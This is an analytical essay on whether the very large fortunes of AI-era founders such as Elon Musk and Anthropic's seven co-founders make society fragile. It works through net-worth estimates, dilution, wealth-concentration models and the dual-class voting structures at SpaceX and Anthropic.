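# Very large personal fortunes of AI-era company founders as a single point of failure for society

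## The claim and the fortunes it concerns

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes a whole system fail, because nothing else can do its job in time. Engineers look for such parts in power grids and computer networks. The same idea can be applied to the founders of companies that have become very valuable in the AI boom. The claim is that a few of them have so much wealth that institutions depend on their choices, and that one founder's error, death, coercion or ill will could therefore do damage that nobody else could repair.

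The best known of these founders is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Musk became the first person worth more than a trillion dollars when SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026, according to The New York Times' *Who was the first billionaire?* (2026). Others are Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and the seven founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026.

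### Four steps

The claim is that a few people hold very large fortunes, which give them influence over institutions such as governments, parties, armies and markets, and that the institutions come to depend on these people. If one of these people then failed, the failure would spread to others who never dealt with that person.

Each step can be true while the next is false. An heir who keeps $50 billion in index funds, gives to no campaign and sits on no board has hardly any influence. A donor who pays for a tenth of a party's campaign has influence, but the party does not depend on that donor if it can find the money elsewhere. A research institute may depend entirely on one patron and close the year after the patron dies, yet very little changes outside it. Proving that the fortunes exist is easy, but it leaves most of the claim unproven. Dependence can also arise without a fortune. A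 volunteer who alone understands a piece of software that many banks run may be hard to replace and quite poor.

Much of the public argument about these fortunes concerns the first two steps. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2026), economists at Berkeley, open a letter supporting Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax on billionaires with the sentence "Democracies become oligarchies when wealth becomes too concentrated." Zucman went further in The Guardian on 16 June 2026, four days after the SpaceX listing, writing that Musk's fortune carries the power to stifle competition, shape public debate, influence policy and buy elections, as quoted in Raw Story's *Economist warns Musk's trillionaire fortune is a 'grave threat' to democracy worldwide* (2026). The same article cites two comparisons to ancient Rome from that week. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that the wealth of a handful of men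 outgrew the rules of the republic, and Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management recalled Crassus, who used his fortune to back Julius Caesar.

These are arguments about rule by the rich. They would still hold if fifty billionaires shared the power and losing any one of them mattered little. The single-point-of-failure claim also requires a particular person whose loss or bad judgment nobody else can compensate for. Zucman comes closest to it when he writes that no one should want one individual to be worth a trillion dollars, whatever that individual's virtues, since a society that is safe only while one man behaves well is fragile in this sense.

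### Two neighbouring claims

People often confuse this claim with the complaint that inequality is unfair. A chart described in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) illustrates the difference. Steven Rattner, who ran President Obama's auto task force, posted it on the day of Anthropic's listing. It compares the $433 billion in shares that some 5,300 Anthropic founders and employees held that day with the $432 billion combined net worth of the poorest third of US households, roughly 45 million of them. Anyone who thinks such a gap is unjust will find the chart damning, but it has little bearing on fragility. Most of the $433 billion belongs to thousands of employees, and owning those shares doesn't make any one of them essential to an institution. A society could halve the gap by raising the incomes of the poor and still depend on founders just as much.

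The claim is also separate from the worry that a few companies dominate the market for AI. Breaking up a dominant company can make its owner richer. In 1911 the government forced John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, to break the company into dozens of smaller ones. The pieces rose in value, and on 29 September 1916 he became America's first billionaire, at least in part because of the break-up, as the historian Christopher McKnight Nichols told The New York Times. Conversely, Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, more than twice what its seven founders hold together, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. This concentration among companies would remain if all seven founders gave away everything they own.

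Writers on AI risk make a similar distinction between wealth and power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the danger of "radically concentrating wealth" under economic disruption, and the danger that a dictator or a rogue company uses AI to seize power under a separate heading.

### What a net worth figure measures

Net worth is the value of what a person owns minus what they owe. A founder's net worth is nearly all paper wealth, the market value of shares they have not sold. Forbes and Bloomberg, the main compilers of rich lists, take the number of shares from company filings, multiply it by the day's price, and add estimates for private companies and other property.

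Musk's net worth is volatile because it depends on a share price multiplied by a very large number of shares. *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days* (Burleigh, 2026) puts his holding at around 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, so each one-dollar change in the share price moves his net worth by about $4.76 billion. At the price of just under $162 on 8 October 2026, the holding was worth about $770 billion, more than three-quarters of his fortune. Musk has said of the trillion that "it's not sitting in a bank account." Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, says more generally that people can spend only money and have to sell wealth to get it.

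The Anthropic founders show how wide the gap between paper wealth and cash can be. Each owns between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the $85 price of 20 November. In the offering itself, each sold about 3.38 million shares for roughly $280 million, or about 1.4 percent of the paper figure. A founder who tried to sell the rest quickly would probably push the price down, so the quoted value is roughly an upper estimate of what a fast sale would bring. Paper wealth can still be used without a sale, however, because shares can serve as payment. SpaceX bought the company behind the programming tool Cursor for $60 billion in its own shares, which was barely 2 percent of its market value, according to *La fortuna de Musk haría sonrojarse a Rockefeller* (Cyran, 2026). The buyer in that case was the company, not Musk personally.

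Owning a company is also different from controlling it. Anthropic's founders together own about 13 percent of the company, a stake worth about $142 billion at a valuation of around $1.1 trillion, but they hold 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes because of how the company structures its shares. Rich lists measure only the value of the stake. If the worry is about who can make decisions, voting power may matter more, and a founder far down the list can have more control in practice than someone far above.

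Even as a measure of ownership, net worth is an estimate, and estimates differ. MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026) uses Bloomberg's index and puts Musk's June peak at $1.32 trillion. IANS's *Elon Musk's net worth slips below $1 trillion mark again* (2026) uses Forbes data and puts it at $1.45 trillion. The $130 billion difference is about as large as Huang's whole fortune at the start of December. Part of the difficulty is deciding which shares to count. An August filing lists about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares for Musk, including options and unvested awards (shares he receives only if he meets certain conditions), but compilers usually leave out unvested performance shares.

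### How large the fortunes are

Forbes's annual list, which The Spokesman-Review (2026) reprinted, put Musk's fortune at $839 billion on 1 March 2026, before SpaceX went public. The listing in June raised it to $1.2 trillion. By 25 June it had fallen to $957 billion, according to *Elon Musk loses his trillionaire crown as SpaceX and Tesla shares slide* (Young, 2026), and in August it fell below $700 billion. His fortune passed $1 trillion again on 5 October but fell back below that three days later, after a report that SpaceX planned to raise $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. On 3 December Bloomberg's index put his fortune above $900 billion, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026).

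Huang's fortune is much smaller and just as unsteady. Nvidia shares fell 9.3 percent in one day in early November, after Democratic victories in the midterm elections raised fears of tighter rules on data centres, and Huang lost $15.1 billion. The world's 500 richest people together lost $185 billion, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world’s top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026) reports. The episode shows that politics can affect large fortunes, as well as be affected by them. By 1 December, Forbes put Huang's fortune at $133 billion, down $44 billion in a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (2026). His fortune and Nvidia's share price had both fallen by about a quarter, as expected given that he owns little besides Nvidia stock.

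Ellison, who owns 40 percent of Oracle, gained $101 billion in September 2025 when an earnings report sent the company's shares up 36 percent, and lost an estimated $34 billion of it within two days. Forbes estimated his fortune at $176.8 billion on 8 October 2026. Its annual list for 2025 gave about $65 billion for Zhang Yiming, the Chinese founder of ByteDance, which built TikTok.

The seven Anthropic founders have fortunes of about $20 billion each. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) reaches the same figure from the $83 offering price and compares it with the fortune of Rupert Murdoch and his family. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledges are voluntary and the company's filing describes them as not legally binding, so for now the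 whole amount counts as theirs. Musk's fortune is about 45 times as large as each of theirs, so an argument that applies to him may not apply to them.

### The Rockefeller comparison

Economists usually compare fortunes a century apart by dividing each by the national output of its day. Adjusting only for consumer prices gives a very different result. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at $900 million in 1913, his biographer Ron Chernow estimates. That is $30.4 billion in today's prices, closer to an Anthropic founder's fortune than to Huang's. But the American economy was far smaller in 1913. MarketWatch calculates that Rockefeller's fortune equaled 2.3 percent of that year's gross domestic product (GDP) of $39.5 billion, while Musk's $1.02 trillion in early October equaled 3.1 percent of a GDP of $32.56 trillion. Cyran, who uses Rockefeller's fortune at his death in 1937 and Musk's near the June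 peak, puts Musk's at over 4 percent and Rockefeller's at half that.

Musk's lead varies a good deal from day to day. The table shows several of the year's estimates, each divided by the same $32.56 trillion.

| Date (2026) | Musk's estimated net worth | Share of US annual output | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $1.2 trillion | 3.7% | The New York Times |
| June peak | $1.32 trillion | 4.1% | MarketWatch |
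| 25 June | $957 billion | 2.9% | Young |
| August low | under $700 billion | under 2.2% | MarketWatch |
| 8 October | $987 billion | 3.0% | Burleigh |
| 3 December | over $900 billion | about 2.8% | NEWSru.co.il |

In August, then, Musk was slightly behind the Rockefeller of 1913, after being well behind a year earlier. Writing in July 2025 for the Stone Center (2025), a centre for research on inequality, Krugman judged that Rockefeller had probably been the richer man. That was reasonable when Musk's fortune was nearer 1 percent of output, but market changes have since made it out of date.

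The ratio is only a rough gauge. Wealth is a stock, an amount that exists at a moment, while output is a flow, an amount produced over a year. Dividing one by the other gives a length of time. The United States produces 3.1 percent of a year's output in about eleven days, and Rockefeller's 2.3 percent comes to a little over eight. The ratio does not mean that Musk owns 3.1 percent of the economy or receives 3.1 percent of its income. Share prices also include profits that investors expect decades from now, so a change in investors' expectations can move the ratio by a third while factories and launch pads operate as before. The estimates for 1913 also rest on sparse records. The gauge is rougher still when the wealth and the output cover different places. For example, the headline of *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) compares the $15.1 trillion held by all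 the world's billionaires with the yearly output of one country.

A cleaner method compares one stock with another by dividing the wealth of the richest by the wealth of all households. Zucman has done this for the top 0.00001 percent of Americans, which in 2024 meant 19 households. The group's share of US household wealth was 0.1 percent in 1982, 1.2 percent in 2023 and 1.8 percent in 2024, according to Quartz. The 2024 share was worth $2.6 trillion, and a household needed at least $45 billion to be in the group, according to Common Dreams (2025). Huang's present fortune is well above that threshold, but none of the Anthropic founders' fortunes reach it.

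In his June 2026 column, Zucman compared the fortunes of the same top 0.00001 percent with American output and wrote that their owners could afford to buy 14 percent of a year's production. The fortunes had grown since the 1.8 percent figure, but most of the difference comes from the denominator, since American households own several times what the country produces in a year. Selling enough stock to buy that much would also be difficult. Musk's share of household wealth looks modest. The 2024 figures imply a total of about $144 trillion, of which his $900 billion would be about 0.6 percent, and less if the total has grown since.

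Still, the growth at the very top is real and concentrated among unusually few people. Krugman read the data in 2025 as showing that the richest few hundred or few thousand Americans held about the same share of national wealth as their counterparts around 1900. Within that group, wealth has become more concentrated. Rattner (2026) calculates that the four richest Americans, Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Michael Dell, now hold more relative to GDP than the thirty richest did in 1918. Gioino reports that 29 people worldwide hold over a quarter of all billionaire wealth, compared with 7 percent in 2017. Whether four people or thirty hold a given sum matters far more to a claim about dependence on one person than to a complaint about inequality, because fewer holders leave fewer people to step in when one of them fails.

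## How founders' fortunes grow so large

A founder's fortune is roughly the fraction of the company they own multiplied by the company's value. Differences in that fraction, rather than in valuation, explain most of the gap between Elon Musk's fortune and those of Anthropic's founders.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owned between 232 and 244 million shares before the November offering, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $85 a share, a valuation of $1.1 trillion implies about 13 billion shares, so each founder owns a little under 1.9 percent of the company, worth $20 billion. Lichtenberg's figure is 1.4 percent because he also counts shares that do not exist yet, such as those Amazon will receive if its loans to Anthropic convert into stock.

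Fortune (2026) reports that Musk owned 42 percent of SpaceX shortly before its listing. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists about 6.07 billion shares for him, but 1.3 billion of these were awards he had not yet earned. Without them, he had 4.77 billion of roughly 11.3 billion shares, or 42 percent. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives a higher figure of 48.4 percent because it also counts the unearned shares and Musk's options.

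At the offering prices of $135 for SpaceX and $83 for Anthropic, Musk's stake was worth $644 billion and an Anthropic founder's $20 billion, a ratio of about 32. SpaceX was worth only about one and a half times as much as Anthropic, which explains little of the gap. A factor of seven comes from the division of the Anthropic founders' holdings among seven people. The remaining factor of three comes from the share the founders kept, since Musk held 40 percent of SpaceX after the offering and the seven Anthropic founders together held 13 percent of their company. If one person had held all seven stakes, that fortune would have been about as large as Jensen Huang's.

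An equal split among founders is unusual. Founders' pay normally diverges over time according to their jobs, says Robin Ferracone of the pay consultancy Farient Advisors, cited in 张's Chinese summary of Fortune's analysis, *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*. Anthropic, however, pays its founders under a policy of internal pay parity, according to Gerut (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. SpaceX, by contrast, granted Musk the 1.3 billion restricted shares in the months before its listing. He earns them only if the company reaches very high market values and meets goals that include a settlement on Mars and data centres in space. They would be worth $650 to $700 billion if he meets every target, according to the same summary. Musk also has older options to buy about 350 million shares at $8.40 each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form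 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the offering price, those options were worth about $45 billion, more than twice an Anthropic founder's whole stake. Pay awards can therefore offset the dilution of a founder's stake in funding rounds.

### Dilution

When a company issues new shares in a funding round, the founder's fraction of the company falls, which is called dilution. Suppose a founder holds 8 million of a start-up's 10 million shares, or 80 percent, and investors value the company at $40 million, or $4 a share. They buy 2.5 million new shares for $10 million, so the founder now holds 64 percent of 12.5 million shares. The founder's stake is still worth $32 million, because the company is now worth $50 million, counting the new cash. Two years later, investors pay $40 a share for another 2.5 million new shares. The founder's fraction falls to 53 percent, but the company is now worth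 $600 million and the stake $320 million.

Each funding round generally reduces every existing owner's share of the company by a proportion equal to the money raised divided by the company's value after the round. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a value of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at $965 billion, according to the trading platform Augment's page *Anthropic's S-1*. The first round diluted existing owners by about 8 percent and the second by about 7 percent. Someone who owned 1 percent of Anthropic before February owned about 0.86 percent after May, but the stake's value had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.3 billion.

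Issuing shares to employees also dilutes founders, but the company receives labour for these shares instead of cash. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards. Together, these options and awards make up about 17 percent of the company on the widest share count, compared with 10 percent for the seven founders.

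AI companies dilute their founders heavily because they need so much money for chips and data centres. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cash overall. But the same funding rounds also raise valuations. Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose by $585 billion, of which only $65 billion was new money. The rest came from a higher share price, which investors paid because they expected the extra computing power to bring in far more revenue. Investors who buy 7 percent of a company set the price used to value the other 93 percent. That price can depend on very few companies. PitchBook points out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest business partners, so a cutback by either would hurt its revenue and its funding at once.

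SpaceX sold rocket launches and satellite internet before it spent heavily on AI, and its operations brought in $5.8 billion of cash in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. That cash probably helped Musk keep a large stake in the company for so long. But SpaceX now needs outside money as well. It spent $19.6 billion on investments in 2025, nearly three times what its operations brought in. In the June offering it sold 555.6 million new shares for $75 billion, which reduced Musk's stake from about 42 to 40 percent.

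### Why fortunes spread apart without unequal skill

Skill and effort surely explain part of why some founders end up far richer than others, but chance alone can produce very unequal fortunes when gains and losses are proportional to what a person already has. Economists call this random proportional growth.

Suppose 1,024 equally skilled investors start with $1 million each, and every year each fortune has an equal chance of doubling or halving. After ten years, the typical investor has had five good years and five bad ones and is back at $1 million. On average, one investor will have had ten good years and will have $1.02 billion, and ten more will have had nine good years and will have $256 million each. The whole group will have about $9.5 billion, so the luckiest investor will hold about 11 percent of the total and the luckiest eleven will hold 38 percent. If interviewed, those eleven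 would credit their good judgment, even though they were no more skilled than the rest.

If nothing else happens, the gaps keep widening. In real economies, people also enter and leave the ranks of the rich, which produces a distribution with a power-law tail. Above some level, the fraction of people with wealth greater than w is proportional to w^(−α), where α is a constant. The smaller α is, the more common enormous fortunes are. The economist Vilfredo Pareto found this pattern in real data more than a century ago.

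A simplified case shows what determines α. Suppose billionaires' fortunes grow 4 percent a year faster than the economy, and 6 percent of billionaires drop out each year through death, ruin or gifts, while new ones enter at $1 billion. A fortune needs ln(w)/0.04 years to reach w billion dollars. The fraction of billionaires who last that long is e^(−0.06 × ln(w)/0.04), which equals w^(−1.5). So α is the exit rate divided by the growth rate, here 1.5, and a fortune ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. Random variation in growth makes very large fortunes more common.

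Small changes in the growth rate greatly affect the size of the largest fortune. Among 4,000 billionaires, roughly the number in the world today, the largest fortune would typically be about $250 billion if α is 1.5. If growth rises from 4 to 5 percent, α falls to 1.2 and the largest fortune is typically about $1 trillion. Musk's $900 billion is closer to the second figure, but a single fortune is far too little evidence to estimate α. The calculation does show that slightly faster growth across the whole group could be enough to produce a trillionaire, who need not be a different kind of person from other billionaires.

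Founders are also more exposed to chance than most investors, because nearly all their wealth is in one company. They are sometimes restricted from selling. Musk, for example, agreed not to sell any SpaceX shares for 366 days after the prospectus date. Timing can matter as much as the choice of investment. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake in Anthropic in 2021 and collapsed the next year. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake, roughly 8 percent of the company, for $884 million in 2024, according to Augment. Even if later funding rounds had diluted that stake by half, it would now be worth more than $40 billion.

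### The yard-sale model

Random growth lets everyone gain at once. In the yard-sale model, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002, total wealth stays fixed and people only trade with one another. Two people meet at random, and a fair coin toss decides which of them wins a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth from the other. The stake depends on the poorer person's wealth because few people risk more than they own on a single deal.

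Each trade under these rules is a fair bet, but in the long run one person ends up with nearly everything. For example, someone with $100 might trade repeatedly with someone who has $900, with 20 percent of the poorer person's current wealth at stake each time. A loss followed by a win takes the $100 to $80 and then $96, while a win followed by a loss takes it to $120 and then $96. Either way, the poorer person is down 4 percent and the richer person has gained $4. The poorer person's average result is still $100, but a few long winning streaks account for much of that average, and the typical result keeps shrinking. The richer person risks only about 2 percent of their wealth on the first trade and can survive a much longer run of losses.

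The mathematician Bruce Boghosian and two colleagues proved in 2015 that the Gini coefficient in this model always rises towards 1. The coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has it all. It rises even if everyone starts with equal wealth, in which case chance alone determines who ends up with nearly all of it.

In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015), Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues studied the model with two extra features. The first is redistribution, which Boghosian had already added in earlier work. Everyone pays a fixed fraction of their wealth, τ, and receives the same fraction of the average wealth, much as under a flat wealth tax whose proceeds are shared equally. If τ is 2 percent a year and average wealth is $100,000, a person with $1 million pays a net $18,000 and a person with $10,000 receives a net $1,800. The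 second feature biases the coin toss towards the wealthier person in proportion to the gap in wealth, and a number ζ sets the strength of the bias.

If redistribution (τ) is stronger than the advantage (ζ), no one comes to hold a lasting share of all wealth. If the advantage is stronger, a single oligarch ends up with a fraction 1 − τ/ζ of all wealth. That fraction is half when the advantage is twice as strong as redistribution, and a fifth when it is a quarter stronger. Simulations with 64 to 512 people came close to this formula, and the match improved as the number of people grew.

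The sharp threshold suggests that a modest change in redistribution could have a large effect at the very top. But the details depend on how the richer person's advantage works. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) explains that in an earlier version by Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer person's odds improve by a fixed amount however small the wealth gap, and the model then jumps straight to one person owning everything.

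Anthropic's share sales in 2026 give one example of the rich having such an advantage in practice. US rules largely restrict private rounds to institutions and wealthy people, and investors in the spring round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. The public could first buy on the stock exchange on 19 November, when trading opened at $111.50. At the close on 4 December the price was $91.88, so the spring investors were up 56 percent and anyone who had bought at the opening was down 18 percent. We cannot estimate ζ from one company's shares over a few months, and private investors lose money on many start-ups that never reach an exchange.

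### What the models leave out

Boghosian and colleagues state that the basic yard-sale model has no births, deaths, migration, production or consumption. Leaving out production matters most for founders, because in the model the oligarch's gain is always somebody else's loss. But most of the wealth of SpaceX's and Anthropic's founders is the value investors place on businesses that did not exist at the start of this century. Some of that value may come at the expense of rivals or workers, but the model cannot show how much of it a founder created and how much they took.

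A founder's death can also split a fortune among several heirs or pass it to a foundation or the state. Large gifts act like redistribution at the top, as the Anthropic founders' pledges would if they keep them. Spending explains why most households accumulate little, but it matters less for these fortunes because nobody can consume $20 billion at any ordinary rate. The model also excludes debt, which has ruined many rich people who borrowed against their shares.

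It is also hard to know where any real country stands relative to the threshold. Boghosian and colleagues suggest that a Gini coefficient for wealth above 0.6 probably means a country has crossed it, and most countries are above 0.6. That inference assumes the model is right about how inequality arises, which is in doubt. The formula also describes where an economy settles after a very long time, and the US distribution is still changing fast. It would therefore be unwise to infer from Musk's share of US household wealth, about 0.6 percent, that ζ exceeds τ by less than 1 percent. The models are better evidence for the narrower claim that extreme fortunes do not require extreme differences in talent, so the size of a fortune is weak evidence of how good its owner's next decision will be.

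### How long top fortunes last

If the richest people changed often, no one would have much time to become indispensable. In the simple yard-sale model, the winner stays the richest permanently, but in the random-growth example with entry and exit, a higher exit rate means more turnover and fewer giant fortunes.

The four richest Americans, Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Michael Dell, all founded or built up companies, and none of them inherited one of the great fortunes of 1918. This suggests that the richest families change over time. New fortunes can appear quickly. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in January 2021 and had about $20 billion each less than six years later. But once founders reach the top, they can stay there for much of their working lives. Bezos, Page and Dell have all been billionaires for more than twenty years.

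Zucman's figures show a rising share of wealth held by the richest 0.00001 percent of Americans, but they cannot show how long individual fortunes stay at the top, because they track a rank that different people have held. Measuring persistence requires following named people, including those who drop off the rich lists. This is difficult because the lists stop covering people who fall below the cut-off.

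Large losses are common, at least on paper. According to *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B wiping $300B off Musk’s fortune* (Randall, 2026), SpaceX lost $400 billion of market value within two weeks of its listing, and Musk lost $300 billion. *Musk said money doesn’t matter* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 1 August his fortune had fallen by almost half from its peak to $684 billion, less than before the listing. He had regained much of the loss by October.

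Anthropic's value has swung as widely. The table shows what 240 million shares, about one founder's stake, were worth at different prices during 2026. The April price is the one at which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, privately sold some of their shares.

| Date (2026) | Price per share | Value of 240 million shares | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
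| April, private sale | $25.91 | $6.2 billion | 张 |
| May and June, funding round | $58.90 | $14.1 billion | Lichtenberg |
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $19.9 billion | Cameron |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $26.8 billion | Cameron |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $23.3 billion | Cameron |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $22.1 billion | EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) |

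The private prices are only a rough guide, partly because buyers in the funding round received shares with extra rights. The total valuations in news reports are rougher still. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the shares closed 13 percent below their opening price. Cameron's reported totals, briefly more than $2 trillion and then $1.27 trillion at the close, suggest a fall of over a third, but they seem to count different numbers of shares. The larger fall came over the following days. By 24 November the shares were below the offering price, and the company had lost nearly $500 billion of market value in four trading days, according to Duprey's *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (2026). On 4 December the shares rose 11 percent, which added about $2.2 billion to each founder's stake.

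Swings of this size are weaker evidence against lasting power than they seem. AI shares tend to fall together, so a bad month can shrink many founders' fortunes without changing their ranking much. At $684 billion, Musk was still several times richer than Huang or Larry Ellison. A lower share price reduces what a founder can buy, borrow or give away, and a founder with large debts might have to sell shares. But Musk had the same number of SpaceX shares and votes on 1 August as at the June peak.

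## How founders keep control with a minority of the shares

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. If every share carries one vote, voting power matches ownership, so the other shareholders can outvote a founder whose stake has been diluted to 20 percent. Dual-class shares can give a founder more voting power than their stake would otherwise carry. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public and reserves another class for the founder and a few early holders, usually with the same claim on profits but more votes per share.

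In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports these figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida.

### Counting votes

A founder's voting control is the founder's votes divided by all votes:

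V = (a + k·b) / (A + k·B)

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has 100 million votes and everyone else has 90 million, so 10 percent of the company gives the founder 52.6 percent of the votes. If a founder owns all the high-vote shares and no others, and each high-vote share has k votes, the founder needs just over 1/(k + 1) of all shares for a majority of the votes. With ten votes a share, that is just over one-eleventh, or about 9.1 percent.

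SpaceX gives one vote to each Class A share and ten to each Class B share. Its registration statement of 1 June 2026 lists 849 million Class A shares for Musk, or 12.3 percent of that class, and 5.57 billion Class B shares, or 93.6 percent. Those percentages imply totals of about 6.91 billion Class A and 5.95 billion Class B shares. Musk therefore has 56.5 billion of the 66.4 billion votes, or 85.1 percent, the figure newspapers reported in May.

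In April, however, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put the figure at 79 percent of the votes on 42 percent of the equity. The official count differs mostly because it includes shares that Musk has not earned. Ervine (2026) notes in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that the 1.3 billion restricted shares that depend on goals such as a Mars settlement already carry votes. The official count also treats his 350 million options as exercised. Without the restricted shares and options, he has 80 percent of the votes and a little over 42 percent of the shares, close to the April figures. The remaining one-point difference in votes may reflect older share counts.

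| Shares counted (each row adds to the one above) | Musk's votes | All votes | Musk's voting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares he has earned | 40.0 billion | 49.9 billion | 80.2% |
| Unearned restricted shares | 53.0 billion | 62.9 billion | 84.3% |
| Options (the 85.1 percent in the filing) | 56.5 billion | 66.4 billion | 85.1% |
| New shares sold in June | 56.5 billion | 67.0 billion | 84.4% |

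The June offering, the largest in history at the time, reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than one percentage point. Three days before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, sent SpaceX a letter. The letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 88.4 percent but doesn't explain the figure. Selling one-vote shares to the public can only lower his percentage. But it could rise if other holders sell their Class B shares, because these generally turn into Class A shares when sold and lose nine of their ten votes. If all the other Class B holders sold, Musk would have about 89 percent without buying any shares.

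SpaceX can also raise money without diluting Musk's votes. Its charter authorises 10 billion Class C shares, which have no votes, and the company can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

### Removing Musk

Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51 percent of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, so they would choose five members of an eight-person board. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds most of those votes, so he can lose these positions only by voting against himself, as the California pension fund CalPERS and the New York City and State comptrollers wrote in a letter quoted in Tully's *‘It’s crazy’* (2026). At most dual-class companies, the board keeps the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even if the founder can later replace the board. SpaceX's rule appears to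 remove that power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

Because of the separate Class B vote, Musk needs only a very small economic stake in SpaceX to keep his position. Once his agreement not to sell expires in June 2027, he could in principle sell every share he has earned. His unearned restricted shares would then make up about 77 percent of the remaining Class B shares, so he could still choose most of the board and block his own dismissal. His only economic stake would be options and awards that might never pay out. Nobody expects him to do this, and the sale would probably crash the share price.

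Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sometimes sue. At SpaceX, only holders of at least 3 percent of the shares can sue directors on the company's behalf. A stake that size was worth about $45 billion at the valuation expected in May. Tully concluded that Musk was probably the only shareholder who would qualify. The registration statement also lists funds run by Antonio Gracias that together hold about 4 percent, but he is a SpaceX director. Most other disputes must go to a Texas business court or to binding arbitration, and shareholders cannot bring class actions.

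The Council of Institutional Investors had asked for SpaceX's share structure to expire after a set number of years, but it does not. Class B shares keep their extra votes when they pass to family members or to trusts set up for succession. If Musk died, his heirs might therefore inherit control of SpaceX along with his money, whether or not they were able to run the company.

### Anthropic's founders and the trust

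Anthropic's seven founders get their voting majority from a single share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own, Founder LLC, holds this Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. Its votes increase automatically when Anthropic issues new stock, so new stock never dilutes them. The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, about 13 percent of the company. If all seven voted those shares the same way, they would have at least 56 percent of the vote.

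No founder controls the Class F share alone, but any four of the seven founders in the voting group can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often described as another co-founder, is not a member and has no say in it. If the members cannot form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as Class A shareholders' votes.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They do not manage the company or set its strategy, but influence it mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Those directors could in principle act together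 to dismiss Dario Amodei, whereas SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk.

The trust's majority of four board seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and send the decision to an employee vote. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The founders' vote therefore decides three seats, the trust decides three, and employees could end up deciding the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement is private, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and the arrangement would be easier to judge if Anthropic published it.

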